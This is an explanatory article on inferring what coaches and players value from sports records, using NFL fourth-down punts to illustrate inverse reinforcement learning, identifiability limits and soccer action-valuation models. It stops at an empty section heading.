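# Inferring What Decision Makers Value from Records of Play

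## What it means to infer values from play

Sports leagues keep detailed records of the choices skilled people made, the situations they faced, and the results. Analysts mostly use these records to estimate how much a choice helps a team win. A smaller line of research uses these choices to infer what players and coaches wanted. It shares its methods with economics, where researchers infer consumers' preferences, and with the part of artificial intelligence that tries to build systems that learn people's aims by observing them.

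A punt from September 2025 illustrates most of the difficulties. In a National Football League (NFL) game, the Baltimore Ravens led the Buffalo Bills 40–38 with 1:33 left. They had the ball on their own 38-yard line and needed three yards on fourth down, their last attempt. Their coach, John Harbaugh, had them punt. Buffalo then drove down the field and won 41–40 with a kick as time ran out. According to Sports Illustrated's *John Harbaugh Explains Controversial Decision to Punt on Final 4th Down* (2025), Brian Burke, an analyst at ESPN, estimated that Baltimore would have had an 8.1% higher chance of winning by trying for the three yards. He considered the case for trying strong with up to four yards to gain and marginal with up to six.

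A team with the ball has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards, and if it succeeds it gets four more. On fourth down the coach has three options. The team can "go for it", which means running an ordinary play and giving the opponent the ball where the play ends if it falls short. It can punt, kicking the ball away so that the opponent takes over farther from scoring. Or it can try a field goal, a kick between the posts worth three points. If the kick misses, the opponent generally gets the ball at the place of the kick. The Ravens were on their own 38, too far away for a field goal, so Harbaugh had to choose between going for it and punting. Gaining three yards would have let Baltimore run out the clock, but a failed attempt would have given Buffalo the ball close enough to kick the winning field goal.

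Why did he punt? He may have made a mistake; Harbaugh himself described a fast sequence of events. He may dislike risk, and weigh the bad outcome more heavily than its probability warrants. "If you don't get it, they're in field goal range," he told reporters, as Sports Illustrated quoted him. He may have been protecting his job. Harbaugh added that punting was probably what most people would do, and a coach who loses in the usual way may expect more forgiveness than one who loses on a gamble. (The same remark would also suit a coach who takes common practice as a guide to what works.)

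Or Harbaugh may have known something that was missing from Burke's model. Three days after the game, quarterback Lamar Jackson said the Ravens had punted because he had cramps in both calves. NBC Sports' *Lamar Jackson says his calf cramps forced Ravens to punt late* called this explanation more sensible than Harbaugh's own. In the Baltimore Ravens' account of the aftermath, Harbaugh did not second-guess the punt and recalled that Jackson was coming off the field at that point.

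An example with invented numbers shows how much the cramps could matter. Suppose that a successful attempt wins the game for certain, a failed one leaves Baltimore a 40% chance of winning, and a punt leaves it 65%. If the Ravens gain the three yards 55% of the time, going for it wins with probability 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.73. That is eight percentage points better than punting, close to Burke's gap. If Jackson's cramps cut the success rate to 40%, the probability falls to 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64, one point worse than punting. An analyst whose data omit the cramps would count the punt as an error in both cases.

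In October 2026 Lane Kiffin, coach of the college team LSU, also punted with less than a yard to gain, when his team led Kentucky 27–24 with 1:46 left. LSU lost. *Lane Kiffin's 4th-And-1 Punt* (Guilbeau, 2026) lists good arguments for the punt: Kentucky had no timeouts left, and LSU's defence had held it to missed field goals on its last two possessions. A coach can see how well his defence is playing that night, which a model built on past seasons mostly can't account for, but he can also read too much into two missed kicks. Both coaches faced public questions about their punts, so it isn't obvious that punting is still the safe choice for a coach's career.

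### Two senses of "value"

Sports analysts and researchers who study preferences both estimate "values", but they mean different things by the word. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) uses it in the sports analysts' sense, in which a value function assigns a number to each game situation and a good decision leads to a situation with a higher number. The two main measures of this kind in American football are win probability and expected points. Win probability is the chance that the team with the ball wins. Expected points is the average net number of points to come, which many analysts count only as far as the next score. The two measures can favor different decisions. For example, a team two points ahead with 93 seconds left gains little from raising its expected points if doing so gives the opponent one more chance. Brill and colleagues call expected points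 the wrong objective because teams play to win.

In the second sense, a value is something the decision maker cares about, such as winning, and perhaps also keeping a job, sparing an injured player or avoiding ridicule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys attempts to infer such values from observed choices.

An action can score very high in the first sense while revealing almost nothing in the second. In September 2021 Harbaugh's Ravens led the Kansas City Chiefs 36–35 with 1:05 left and faced fourth-and-1 (fourth down, one yard to gain) on their own 43. Harbaugh went for it, and Jackson ran for two yards, which secured the win. The league's Next Gen Stats service estimated that the decision added 25 percent to Baltimore's win probability. But it revealed almost nothing about Harbaugh's motives, because a coach who wanted only to win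 would have made the same choice as one who worried about his job or liked to gamble. The 2025 punt looks poor by the first measure but is potentially far more informative by the second, because in that situation the different motives lead to different choices.

### The forward problem: from rewards to behaviour

Researchers describe the game as a Markov decision process, a model in which the present situation (the *state*) and the present choice (the *action*) fix the probabilities of what happens next. For fourth downs, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, define the state by which team has the ball, the down, the field position in ten-yard groups, and the yards still to gain. The actions are go, field goal and punt. Harbaugh's decision becomes "Baltimore's ball, fourth down, 61 to 70 yards from the end zone, three yards to gain".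 The same description fits many first-quarter plays, because the state leaves out the score and the clock. Sandholtz and colleagues omitted them because including them would have spread the data too thinly, and later sorted the plays by win probability to compensate.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may be fixed (always punt on fourth-and-3 from a given spot on the field) or random (punt 80% of the time). A *reward function* is a numerical description of what the decision maker wants. Sandholtz and colleagues assign 6.95 points to a touchdown (six plus the average yield of the bonus attempt that follows) and 3 to a field goal. They subtract the same amounts when the opponent scores, and subtract 2 when the team concedes a safety by being stopped in its own end zone. A simpler reward function, based only on winning, assigns 1 to a win and 0 to a loss.

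The *action value*, or Q-value, ties these together. It is the total reward to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following policy π afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[r(s')+V^{\pi}(s')\bigr]$$

Here *p* is the probability of landing in each possible next state *s′*, *r* is the reward collected there, and *V* is the reward from then on. With the win-only reward, the 0.73 for going for it came from this calculation with two possible next states. The policy followed afterwards matters because the value of a punt depends on how both teams play the remaining 90 seconds. Sandholtz and colleagues assume that everyone then plays like the league average.

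One more piece stands between rewards and behaviour. A *planner* is the process, rational or biased, that turns a decision maker's reward function into a policy. The perfect planner always takes the action with the highest value. People don't, so many researchers assume *Boltzmann rationality*, under which better actions are more likely and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

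The number β sets how sharply the decision maker responds to differences in value. With the same invented values as before, 0.73 for going and 0.65 for punting, the coach punts half the time at β = 0, about 31% of the time at β = 10, and less than 2% of the time at β = 50.

Rawat and Rust describe two ways to derive this formula. In machine learning, it comes from adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, which stops the best policy from settling on a single action. Economists derive it by assuming that a person always chooses the best option but acts partly on information the analyst cannot see, so the choices only look random to the analyst. On the economists' reading, Harbaugh's punt could have been the right choice given what he knew about Jackson's legs, rather than a mistake. We cannot tell from the formula which reading is true of a given coach, though the difference matters a good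 deal for what we conclude about him.

The *forward problem* is to compute behaviour from a known reward function and a known planner. In chess, the standard example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that optimise it by playing against themselves have long surpassed the best humans. Fourth-down calculators solve a small forward problem. Brill and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to estimate the probability of each action's possible outcomes, look up the win probability after each outcome, and pick the action with the highest average win probability.

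### The inverse problem: from behaviour to rewards

The *inverse problem* is to infer the rewards from the behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Operations researchers use a closely related method, inverse optimisation, to find the objective under which the observed decisions are optimal or nearly so. Sandholtz and colleagues use this second method. They take a family of possible objectives, work out what a coach with each objective would do in every fourth-down state, and keep the objective whose prescriptions match the real decisions most often.

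Rawat and Rust argue for inferring a reward function instead of simply copying behaviour because a reward function can still be used to predict what people will do when circumstances change, while a copied policy is of little help. They cite a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had been high for so long that researchers had no past variation from which to learn the effect of a cut. The researchers estimated what car owners wanted and used this to compute their likely response to taxes that nobody had tried. Robotics engineers have a different motive. They find it hard to write down a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and would rather infer one from a person doing the task, called the *demonstrator*.

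The same punt fits several combinations of reward and planner. In the invented example, a coach who wants only to win and has a low β will sometimes punt by mistake. A coach who never errs will punt every time if he considers a defeat after a failed gamble sufficiently worse than other defeats. If he goes for it, that kind of defeat has probability 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.27, so an extra penalty of about 0.3, counting a win as 1, cancels the gamble's eight-point advantage. A risk-averse coach who judges each option by his chance of winning if the play goes badly will also punt, because that chance is 0.40 if he goes for it and 0.65 if he punts. Seeing more plays rules out some of these combinations, but even unlimited data would leave many reward functions that fit the same behaviour.

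### Why use sport, and what it lacks

Sport is an unusually good setting for inferring what people value from their choices. In football the official goal is public, so an analyst can compare an inferred reward function with it. An economist studying a family's choice of car has no such goal to compare against. If the inferred and official goals differ in football, either the coach wants something besides winning or the method has gone wrong, which leaves fewer explanations to consider than in most studies of preference. The rules also stay the same for long stretches and change on known dates. The decision makers are skilled, and games and careers depend on their choices.

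Coaches also choose often. Brill and colleagues drew on 600,825 NFL plays from 2006 to 2021. The sample is effectively somewhat smaller, because the plays come from only 4,101 games that produced a winner, and all the plays in a game share its one result. The researchers conclude that far fewer fourth-down decisions are clear-cut than analysts tend to suggest. Still, the same coach faces the same kind of choice for years. Harbaugh went for it in 2021 and punted in 2025. By November 2026 he was coaching the New York Giants and defending another fourth-down decision after a loss, as Wassink reported in *Giants' John Harbaugh defends key 4th-down decision, Jameis Winston chant in loss* (2026).

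Decisions in sport are not randomly assigned, so the record of fourth-down attempts shows only what happened when coaches thought going for it was worthwhile. In some game states, they almost never go for it. Sandholtz and colleagues found their estimates for those states unstable and smoothed them by assuming that an action is worth less the farther the team is from the end zone and from a first down. They also added third-down plays to the data because selection bias distorts the fourth-down record.

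No one can directly observe a coach's true reward function either. Sandholtz and colleagues concede that it may combine win probability with social conformity, past experience and many other things. Asking the coach helps only a little. After the Buffalo game, the men who explained the loss in public did so by citing field-goal range, what most people would do, and cramps.

These gaps lead to three kinds of error. The first is *confounding*, where some factor affects both the choice and its result. For example, if strong offences go for it more often and also succeed more often, their record makes going for it look better than it would be for a weak team. The second is *unobserved context*, which is information that the decision maker had but the data lack, such as the condition of a quarterback's calves. The third is *suboptimal choice*, where people fail to do what would best serve their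 own aims. An analyst who assumes that people always choose well will record a coach's mistakes as his preferences.

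## What behaviour alone can and cannot reveal

Suppose an analyst had a record of every choice a coach would make in every situation. She could predict him without error. Whether she could also tell what he wants is a question of *identifiability*, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. If she assumes that he always does what is best by his own standards, many reward functions still fit his choices. If she assumes nothing about his planner, the process that turns his goals into choices, every reward function fits.

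### Many rewards, one best policy

Even if a coach never errs, his record can't identify a unique reward function. A function that gives the same reward whatever happens makes every policy optimal, so it fits any coach's record. If the analyst excludes that function, she can still multiply all the rewards by the same positive number, or add a constant to every final result, without changing the ranking of policies. These changes are harmless because they affect only the units, so a coach who gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss behaves like one who gets 1 and 0. Adding a constant to every play, however, gives him a reason to lengthen or shorten the game.

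*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, causes more trouble. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, chosen however you like, and build a second reward function from the first:

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now. The decision maker gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over a whole sequence the bonuses cancel, except for an amount that depends on the starting state. No choice can affect that amount, so the best policy stays the same.

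Skalse and Abate (2024) show the effect with a three-state layout in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. A person can go from the start straight to the end or through a middle state. The rewards below are invented, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 on the middle state and 0 on the other two.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
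| Start to middle | 0 | 9 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 0 |
| Start straight to end | 8 | 8 |

Under the original rewards, the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the direct route is worth 8. Under the shaped rewards, the detour is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9, and the direct route is still worth 8. A perfect planner takes the detour in both cases, and a Boltzmann-rational person takes it equally often in both, because the gap is the same. Their behaviour is the same even though a person with the original rewards goes through the middle state to get the later reward, while a person with the shaped rewards likes going there for its own sake.

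In football, for example, analysts often grade a play by expected points added, which is the points scored on the play plus the change in expected points. This grade is the ordinary points reward, shaped with Φ set to expected points and γ set to 1. A coach who cared only about his total grade up to the next score would make the same calls as one who cared only about the points.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large a family of reward functions fits the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational decision maker. With *n* states and *k* actions, there are *n* × *k* rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they supply only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one number per state free. A fourth-down model with three actions therefore has two independent probabilities for every three unknown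 rewards, however many seasons it covers. Cao and colleagues proved that an analyst can pick any long-run value for each state and still find exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) expresses the same limit in terms of shaping, with expert behaviour fixing the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state.

A flawless maximiser's choices show which action is best but not by how much, so an analyst learns more from someone who occasionally makes small mistakes.

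### Watching the same person under different conditions

The two reward functions in the table lead to different choices once the environment changes. Suppose the detour now takes the person to the middle state only half the time, and otherwise takes him straight to the end, where he gets no further reward. With the original rewards, the detour is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5, so he switches to the direct route. With the shaped rewards, he still gets 9 for choosing the detour, wherever it takes him, so he keeps choosing it. Observing one choice under the new conditions is therefore enough to tell which of the two reward functions he has.

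This works because he receives the 9 for making the choice, whether or not he reaches the middle state. If he received it only on reaching that state, the detour would be worth 4.5 on both accounts, and they would agree again. Ng and his co-authors had shown that this kind of reward shaping does not change the best policies in any environment.

For rewards that depend on the state and the action, Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same preferences under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, recovers the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and actions can recover the reward as fully as theory allows, and that the number of experiments she needs grows only logarithmically. *Identifiability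 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers cases where the experimenter cannot choose the environments, such as observing two experts with the same aims in different environments, or one expert whose environment changes over time. The paper also includes a negative result for models with exogenous variables, which the person's actions do not influence, such as the weather in football.

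Researchers cannot redesign football to study a coach, but leagues do change their rules. The method requires the coach's reward to stay the same while conditions change, and that reward may shift during a season if the team is losing and the coach starts to worry about his job.

### What economists fix before they estimate

Economists met the same problem in *dynamic discrete choice*, the study of people who choose repeatedly from a short list of options while considering the future. Rawat and Rust, whose August 2026 survey connects this work to IRL, trace the field to John Rust's 1987 extension of Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices. In these models, a person's choices depend on his discount factor, his rewards, and his beliefs about where each action leads. Rust in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, were among those who showed that choices alone do not determine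 these three things.

In a toy model with ten states and three actions, a policy supplies only 20 independent numbers from which to infer 301 unknowns. These are 30 rewards, 270 independent probabilities in the person's beliefs (nine for each of the 30 pairs of state and action) and one discount factor.

The analyst can recover something without much trouble. Taking logarithms in the Boltzmann formula gives

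$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(a'\mid s)}=\beta\,\bigl[Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')\bigr]$$

so choice frequencies reveal differences in action value, in units set by β. The coach from the earlier example who punts 31% of the time goes for it 69% of the time, and the logarithm of 0.69/0.31 is 0.8. That matches a gap of 0.08 in win probability at β = 10, but also a gap of 0.04 at β = 20.

Inferring rewards from these differences requires assumptions. As Rawat and Rust explain, economists often take the discount factor as known. They usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true frequencies, which the analyst can estimate from the data. They also assume a particular distribution for the unseen influences on choice, usually the one that yields the Boltzmann formula. They may also treat the immediate reward of one action in each state, the *anchor action*, as known. In the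 toy model, this fixes 10 of the 30 rewards, leaving 20 unknowns for the 20 numbers in the policy.

A good anchor is hard to find. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction, where the anchor is the choice to stop reading, because a reader who quits plausibly gets nothing more from the story. A coach on fourth down has no comparable option. An analyst might set the immediate reward of punting to zero, but she would be assuming that a punt brings him no comfort and no protection from criticism, which is what she wants to find out.

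The analyst cannot detect a false anchor from the data, because the model still fits past choices perfectly. It can nonetheless mispredict what happens when conditions change. In an extreme case that Rawat and Rust give, the analyst sets each action's reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person chooses it. The fit is perfect, but she has only assumed that he likes whatever he does often. However, Rawat and Rust also find that certain predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data equally well, so she can make those predictions without knowing which one is true.

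Assuming rational expectations also has a drawback, because different combinations of preferences and beliefs can explain the same choice. In the invented fourth-down example, where a success wins the game, a failure leaves a 40% chance of winning and a punt leaves a 65% chance, going for it is the better choice whenever the chance of success exceeds about 42%. A coach who punts may fear being blamed for a failed attempt, or he may believe that his team succeeds 35% of the time when the true figure is 55%. An analyst who assumes that the coach's beliefs are accurate rules out the second explanation in advance, and will mistake any error in those beliefs for a preference for punting.

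Researchers can also assume the reward and infer beliefs from behaviour, as in the work on professional tennis servers that Rawat and Rust cite. The researchers took the reward to be 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and used the serves to estimate what players believed about their chances. Even then, they had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues more generally that behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, so an observer may be able to narrow the agent's future actions to a set but not to a single action.

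### When the decision maker may be irrational

All of this assumes a planner that is optimal apart from some noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what can be inferred without that assumption. They write the planner as a function *p* that turns a reward function *R* into a policy π. A pair (*p*, *R*) is *compatible* with the observed policy if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer already knows the policy and the environment completely, so she would learn nothing from watching longer.

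They prove that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner makes the two compatible. Let *p* be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π. Then *p*(*R*) = π for every *R*.

Changing the environment doesn't help here, although it did with shaping. The observer gets a longer list of situations and choices, but there is still a planner that ignores its input and outputs that longer list.

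An adviser cannot find a safe course without knowing the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The *regret* of a policy under a given reward function is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that function. Whatever policy the adviser follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

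Let *R* be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The adviser's policy falls somewhere in that gap, and its regret under *R* is its distance from the top. Under −*R*, every preference is reversed and the worst policy becomes the best, so the regret is the distance from the bottom. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so one of them is at least half of it. By the theorem, both *R* and −*R* remain possible, so the adviser cannot know which distance applies.

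### Why simplicity does not settle it

The planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then present three degenerate pairs that fit any policy π:

- The planner puts out π regardless, and the reward is zero everywhere.
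- The planner takes whatever pays most at once, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whatever pays *least* at once, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

Running the planner in a compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so its complexity is close to the minimum. Reversing both parts of any sensible pair describes a person who wants the opposite and plans against their own wants. The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple as the original.

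The theorem about compatible pairs is proved beyond dispute. The claims about simplicity are also proved, but they rest on a less secure assumption about the programming language, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on which language is used. The results hold for languages in which operations such as "reverse the sign" or "take the maximum" are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, but there is no agreed test for whether a language is reasonable. They also show that the simplicity argument still fails when a program's running time is counted as well as its length.

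The last step is the conjecture that the pair people would endorse, with sensible aims and recognisable biases, is noticeably more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer aims from behaviour.

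These arguments are weaker than the theorem. Human biases may well be intricate, but they also shape behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour must produce their effects. The sensible pair could be the shortest way to do that, in which case wrapping the policy in a degenerate planner would only add length. Physicists face a similar problem when they split the history of the world into laws and initial conditions, and most still use simplicity to choose the split.

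Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains a problem. Suppose reversing both signs adds three bits to the program. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so it favours the sensible pair over the reversed one by only eight to one, which is weak protection against getting someone's aims backwards.

### Four readings of a coach who always punts

A coach might punt on every fourth down like the one in the invented example, where going for it would win 73% of the time and punting would win 65%. Each row below predicts all of his punts.

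| Coach | Planner | Reward function | Advice that serves him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame-averse | Perfect | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and a further 0.4 off for losing after a failed attempt | Keep punting |
| Pessimist | Picks the best option, but puts the chance of success at 35% instead of 55% | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | Go for it |
| Indifferent | Punts whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | None, since all choices are equally good |
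| Contrarian | Shares the pessimist's belief and picks the option that looks worst | 1 for a loss, 0 for a win | Punt, and find quicker ways to lose |

For the blame-averse coach, going for it is worth 0.73 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.62, less than the 0.65 for a punt. The pessimist values going for it at 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.61, also less than 0.65. The contrarian wants to lose, and he thinks that a punt loses 35% of the time and an attempt 39%. He punts because he chooses the option that seems less likely to get him what he wants.

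We reject the indifferent coach and the contrarian because of what we know about coaches in general, though the punts are consistent with both. Choosing between the blame-averse coach and the pessimist is harder, and matters more to whoever employs him. An owner could get a blame-averse coach to punt less by promising not to hold failed attempts against him, but a pessimist would punt as before.

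Suppose instead that the owner's analysts show the coach the true success rate, and he starts going for it. He may have been too pessimistic about his chances, or he may have feared blame and now has a published number to point to when an attempt fails. Sandholtz and colleagues face a similar ambiguity in their fourth-down study when they estimate risk preferences from punts.

### Which wrong assumptions do little harm

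In practice, an analyst assumes some planner and hopes the assumption is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong it can be before the inference fails. They suppose unlimited data, so any error in the inferred reward comes from the false assumption. They use two standards of success. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

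If an analyst assumes a perfect planner, any departure from that model is unsafe by both standards. The Boltzmann model is much more robust. An analyst who uses it meets the weaker standard as long as the real person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. She meets the stricter standard only if she is wrong about nothing but β, the sharpness of the person's choices.

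So the Boltzmann model copes well with a coach who is erratic. It does not cope with one who punts most of the time in situations where his own aims favour going for it, because his commonest choice is then the wrong one, and the analyst will conclude that he prefers punting. (Researchers have also tested such failures on simulated demonstrators whose biases they chose themselves.)

None of the standard models tolerates an error in the discount factor or in the dynamics, even by the weaker standard. In 2022 Skalse and Abate supposed that a small error of this kind would leave the inferred preferences roughly right. In 2024 they measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 the opposite ranking, and 0.5 roughly unrelated rankings. They proved that no model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error in the discount factor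 or the dynamics, however small.

The three-state example shows how a tiny error can do this. If the middle state has a potential of −200 instead of 10, the shaped rewards become −180 for entering it and 210 for leaving it. At γ = 0.9 the detour is still worth −180 + 189 = 9, so the shaped and original rewards still agree. At γ = 0.89 the detour is worth 8.9 under the original rewards but 6.9 under the shaped ones, and the direct route is worth 8. An analyst whose discount factor is off by one hundredth therefore cannot rule out a reward function that favours the wrong route.

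Modellers can easily get the dynamics wrong in sport. For example, a model that leaves out Jackson's cramps has the wrong dynamics for that fourth down.

Skalse and Abate found a similar weakness when the observed policy is slightly inaccurate, as it always is with a finite sample. Someone who barely cares about an outcome behaves almost the same whether he mildly wants it or mildly dislikes it, so a small error in the observed policy can make one preference look like the other. They proved that the weakness remains even when such faint preferences are excluded by requiring rewards of a minimum size.

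These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. People who give up 180 to gain 210 a moment later are presumably rare. An analyst with good reasons to exclude such rewards may do much better than the theorems guarantee, but those reasons must come from something other than the behaviour.

### What it costs to get an answer

People often judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because no amount of observation can establish them, and they hope that a small set would be enough to infer the rest from data. That hope seems reasonable, because the theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing, and sports analysts always assume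 something, though each assumption they might make has drawbacks.

She can restrict the reward function, for example to a weighted sum of wins, points and job security. That removes most of the strange candidates, including the 180-for-210 kind. But if the coach also cares about sparing an injured player, the restriction excludes the coach's true reward function too, and the estimates will wrongly attribute the effects of that concern to the terms that remain.

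An analyst can study the planner in tasks where she already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that use such tasks to estimate how sharply people respond to value or what they believe about the dynamics. In one driving study, researchers knew that hitting obstacles is bad and used this to estimate a person's expertise. A football analyst might watch how coaches decide in a simulation that pays them only for wins. She would have to assume that they care only about the payment in the simulation, and that they reason the same way in real games with their jobs at stake.

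She could also ask him, but his answer helps only if she assumes he knows his own motives and reports them honestly. Otherwise it is just more behaviour to explain, like Harbaugh's remark about what most people would do.

Finally, an observer could look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. He has been betting very confidently, and she calls. Calling makes sense if she wants his money and is judging by the cards, but also if she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two versions of Alice have opposite rewards and make the same call, but they reach it through different steps, so someone who could inspect the steps could tell them apart. Variable names might reveal the difference if Alice were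 a computer program, but if she were a person, the observer would first have to work out which signals in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner.

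## Models that value actions by their outcomes

Most sports analysts choose a reward function themselves instead of inferring one. They count goals or points, take the players' behaviour as given, and estimate how much each action adds to the count. This is difficult in soccer because a match has about three goals and more than a thousand actions on the ball. Crediting only the scorer and the player who passed to him would ignore nearly all of those actions, so analysts estimate the value of the game state before and after each action and credit the player with the difference.

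### Expected threat

Karun Singh's expected threat model, or xT, divides the pitch into zones. It gives each zone the probability that a team with the ball there will score before losing it. Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues (2020), in *Valuing On-the-Ball Actions in Soccer*, write the value of a zone *z* as

$$xT(z)=s_z\cdot xG(z)+m_z\sum_{z'}T_{z\to z'}\cdot xT(z')$$

Here *s* is how often players shoot from the zone, *xG* is the share of those shots that go in, and *m* is how often players move the ball instead. *T* is the probability that a move takes the ball to each zone *z′* with the team still in possession. All four come from past matches.

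The invented pitch below has only two zones.

| | Midfield | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Player shoots | 0% | 50% |
| Shots that score | – | 16% |
| Moves that end in midfield | 60% | 40% |
| Moves that end in the box | 10% | 30% |
| Moves that lose the ball | 30% | 30% |

Each zone's value depends on the other's, so the computer starts with zeros and applies the equation repeatedly. The first round gives 0 for midfield and 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for the box. The second gives 0.008 and 0.092, and the third 0.014 and 0.095. After n rounds, each value is the probability of scoring within n actions. The values settle at 0.025 for midfield and 0.10 for the box, so a completed pass from midfield into the box is valued at 0.075. Van Roy and colleagues used 192 zones and a season of English Premier League data, and their values settled after six rounds.

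A coach can read such a grid quickly, but it leaves out a lot. Tackles and dribbles within one zone get no value. Passes back into a team's own penalty area, which happen about 19 times a game, get a value close to zero, although losing the ball there can let the opponent score. The socceraction software package computes these values, and its documentation, *Expected Threat (xT)*, recommends using them only for moves that keep possession.

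### Scoring and conceding

Decroos, Bransen and colleagues (2019), in *Actions Speak Louder than Goals*, use more of the record and count the danger at both ends. They call their method VAEP, for "valuing actions by estimating probabilities". The value of an action is the change in the team's chance of scoring minus the change in its chance of conceding:

$$V(a)=\Delta P_{\text{score}}-\Delta P_{\text{concede}}$$

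Two classifiers, trained on past game states, estimate the chances that the team with the ball will score or concede within the next ten actions. Their inputs are the last three actions (type, result, location, body part, speed of play), the time and the score. About 1.5% of game states lead to a goal for the team with the ball, and 0.5% to a goal against it.

Barcelona's last goal in a 3–0 win at Real Madrid in December 2017 shows how players get credit for their actions. Lionel Messi dribbled past a defender into the penalty area, which raised the chance of scoring from 0.03 to 0.08 and earned him 0.05. He then passed backwards, away from the crowd in front of goal, to Aleix Vidal. The pass raised the chance to 0.17 and earned Messi another 0.09. A model based only on location would probably have lowered his credit for moving the ball away from the goal.

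Vidal earned 0.83 for scoring but would have lost 0.17 for missing. If 17% of such shots go in, the average credit for shooting is 0.17 × 0.83 − 0.83 × 0.17 = 0. His decision to shoot was the same either way, so the 0.83 measures the result rather than the quality of the choice.

Nobody knows the true value of Messi's pass, so Decroos and colleagues tested the probabilities used to estimate it. Their classifiers predicted goals better than versions that used only the location and type of the action. They also compared player ratings with market values. The ten players whom VAEP rated highest in the 2017/18 Premier League had a combined market value of €1,110 million, against €947 million for the top ten by goals and assists. This suggests that the ratings are consistent with how clubs value players, though clubs also make mistakes.

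### Values from tracking data

VAEP learns from event data, which record each action with the ball but not where the other players are. Tracking data give the positions of all 22 players and the ball at least ten times a second. Fernández, Bornn and Cervone (2020), in *A framework for the fine-grained evaluation of the instantaneous expected value*, used tracking data from 633 Premier League matches to estimate *expected possession value* (EPV) at any moment. They count 1 if the team with the ball scores the next goal and −1 if the other team does, and ignore goals more than 15 seconds away.

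They split the estimate by what the player on the ball might do next, which is to pass, to keep the ball for another second, or to shoot:

$$EPV=\sum_{a}P(a\mid\text{situation})\times E[\text{outcome}\mid a,\text{situation}]$$

A pass can go anywhere, so one neural network estimates how likely the player is to choose each of about 7,000 locations. Another estimates the chance that a pass there will succeed, and two more estimate what follows a successful pass and a failed one. Coaches can examine these estimates separately. In one situation, the overall value was 0.032, and the best available pass would have raised it to 0.112.

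The predicted values closely matched the average results in matches that the researchers had held back for testing. This test covers only actions that players took, so a model can do well on it and still assign the wrong value to a pass that players rarely try.

### Learned Q-functions

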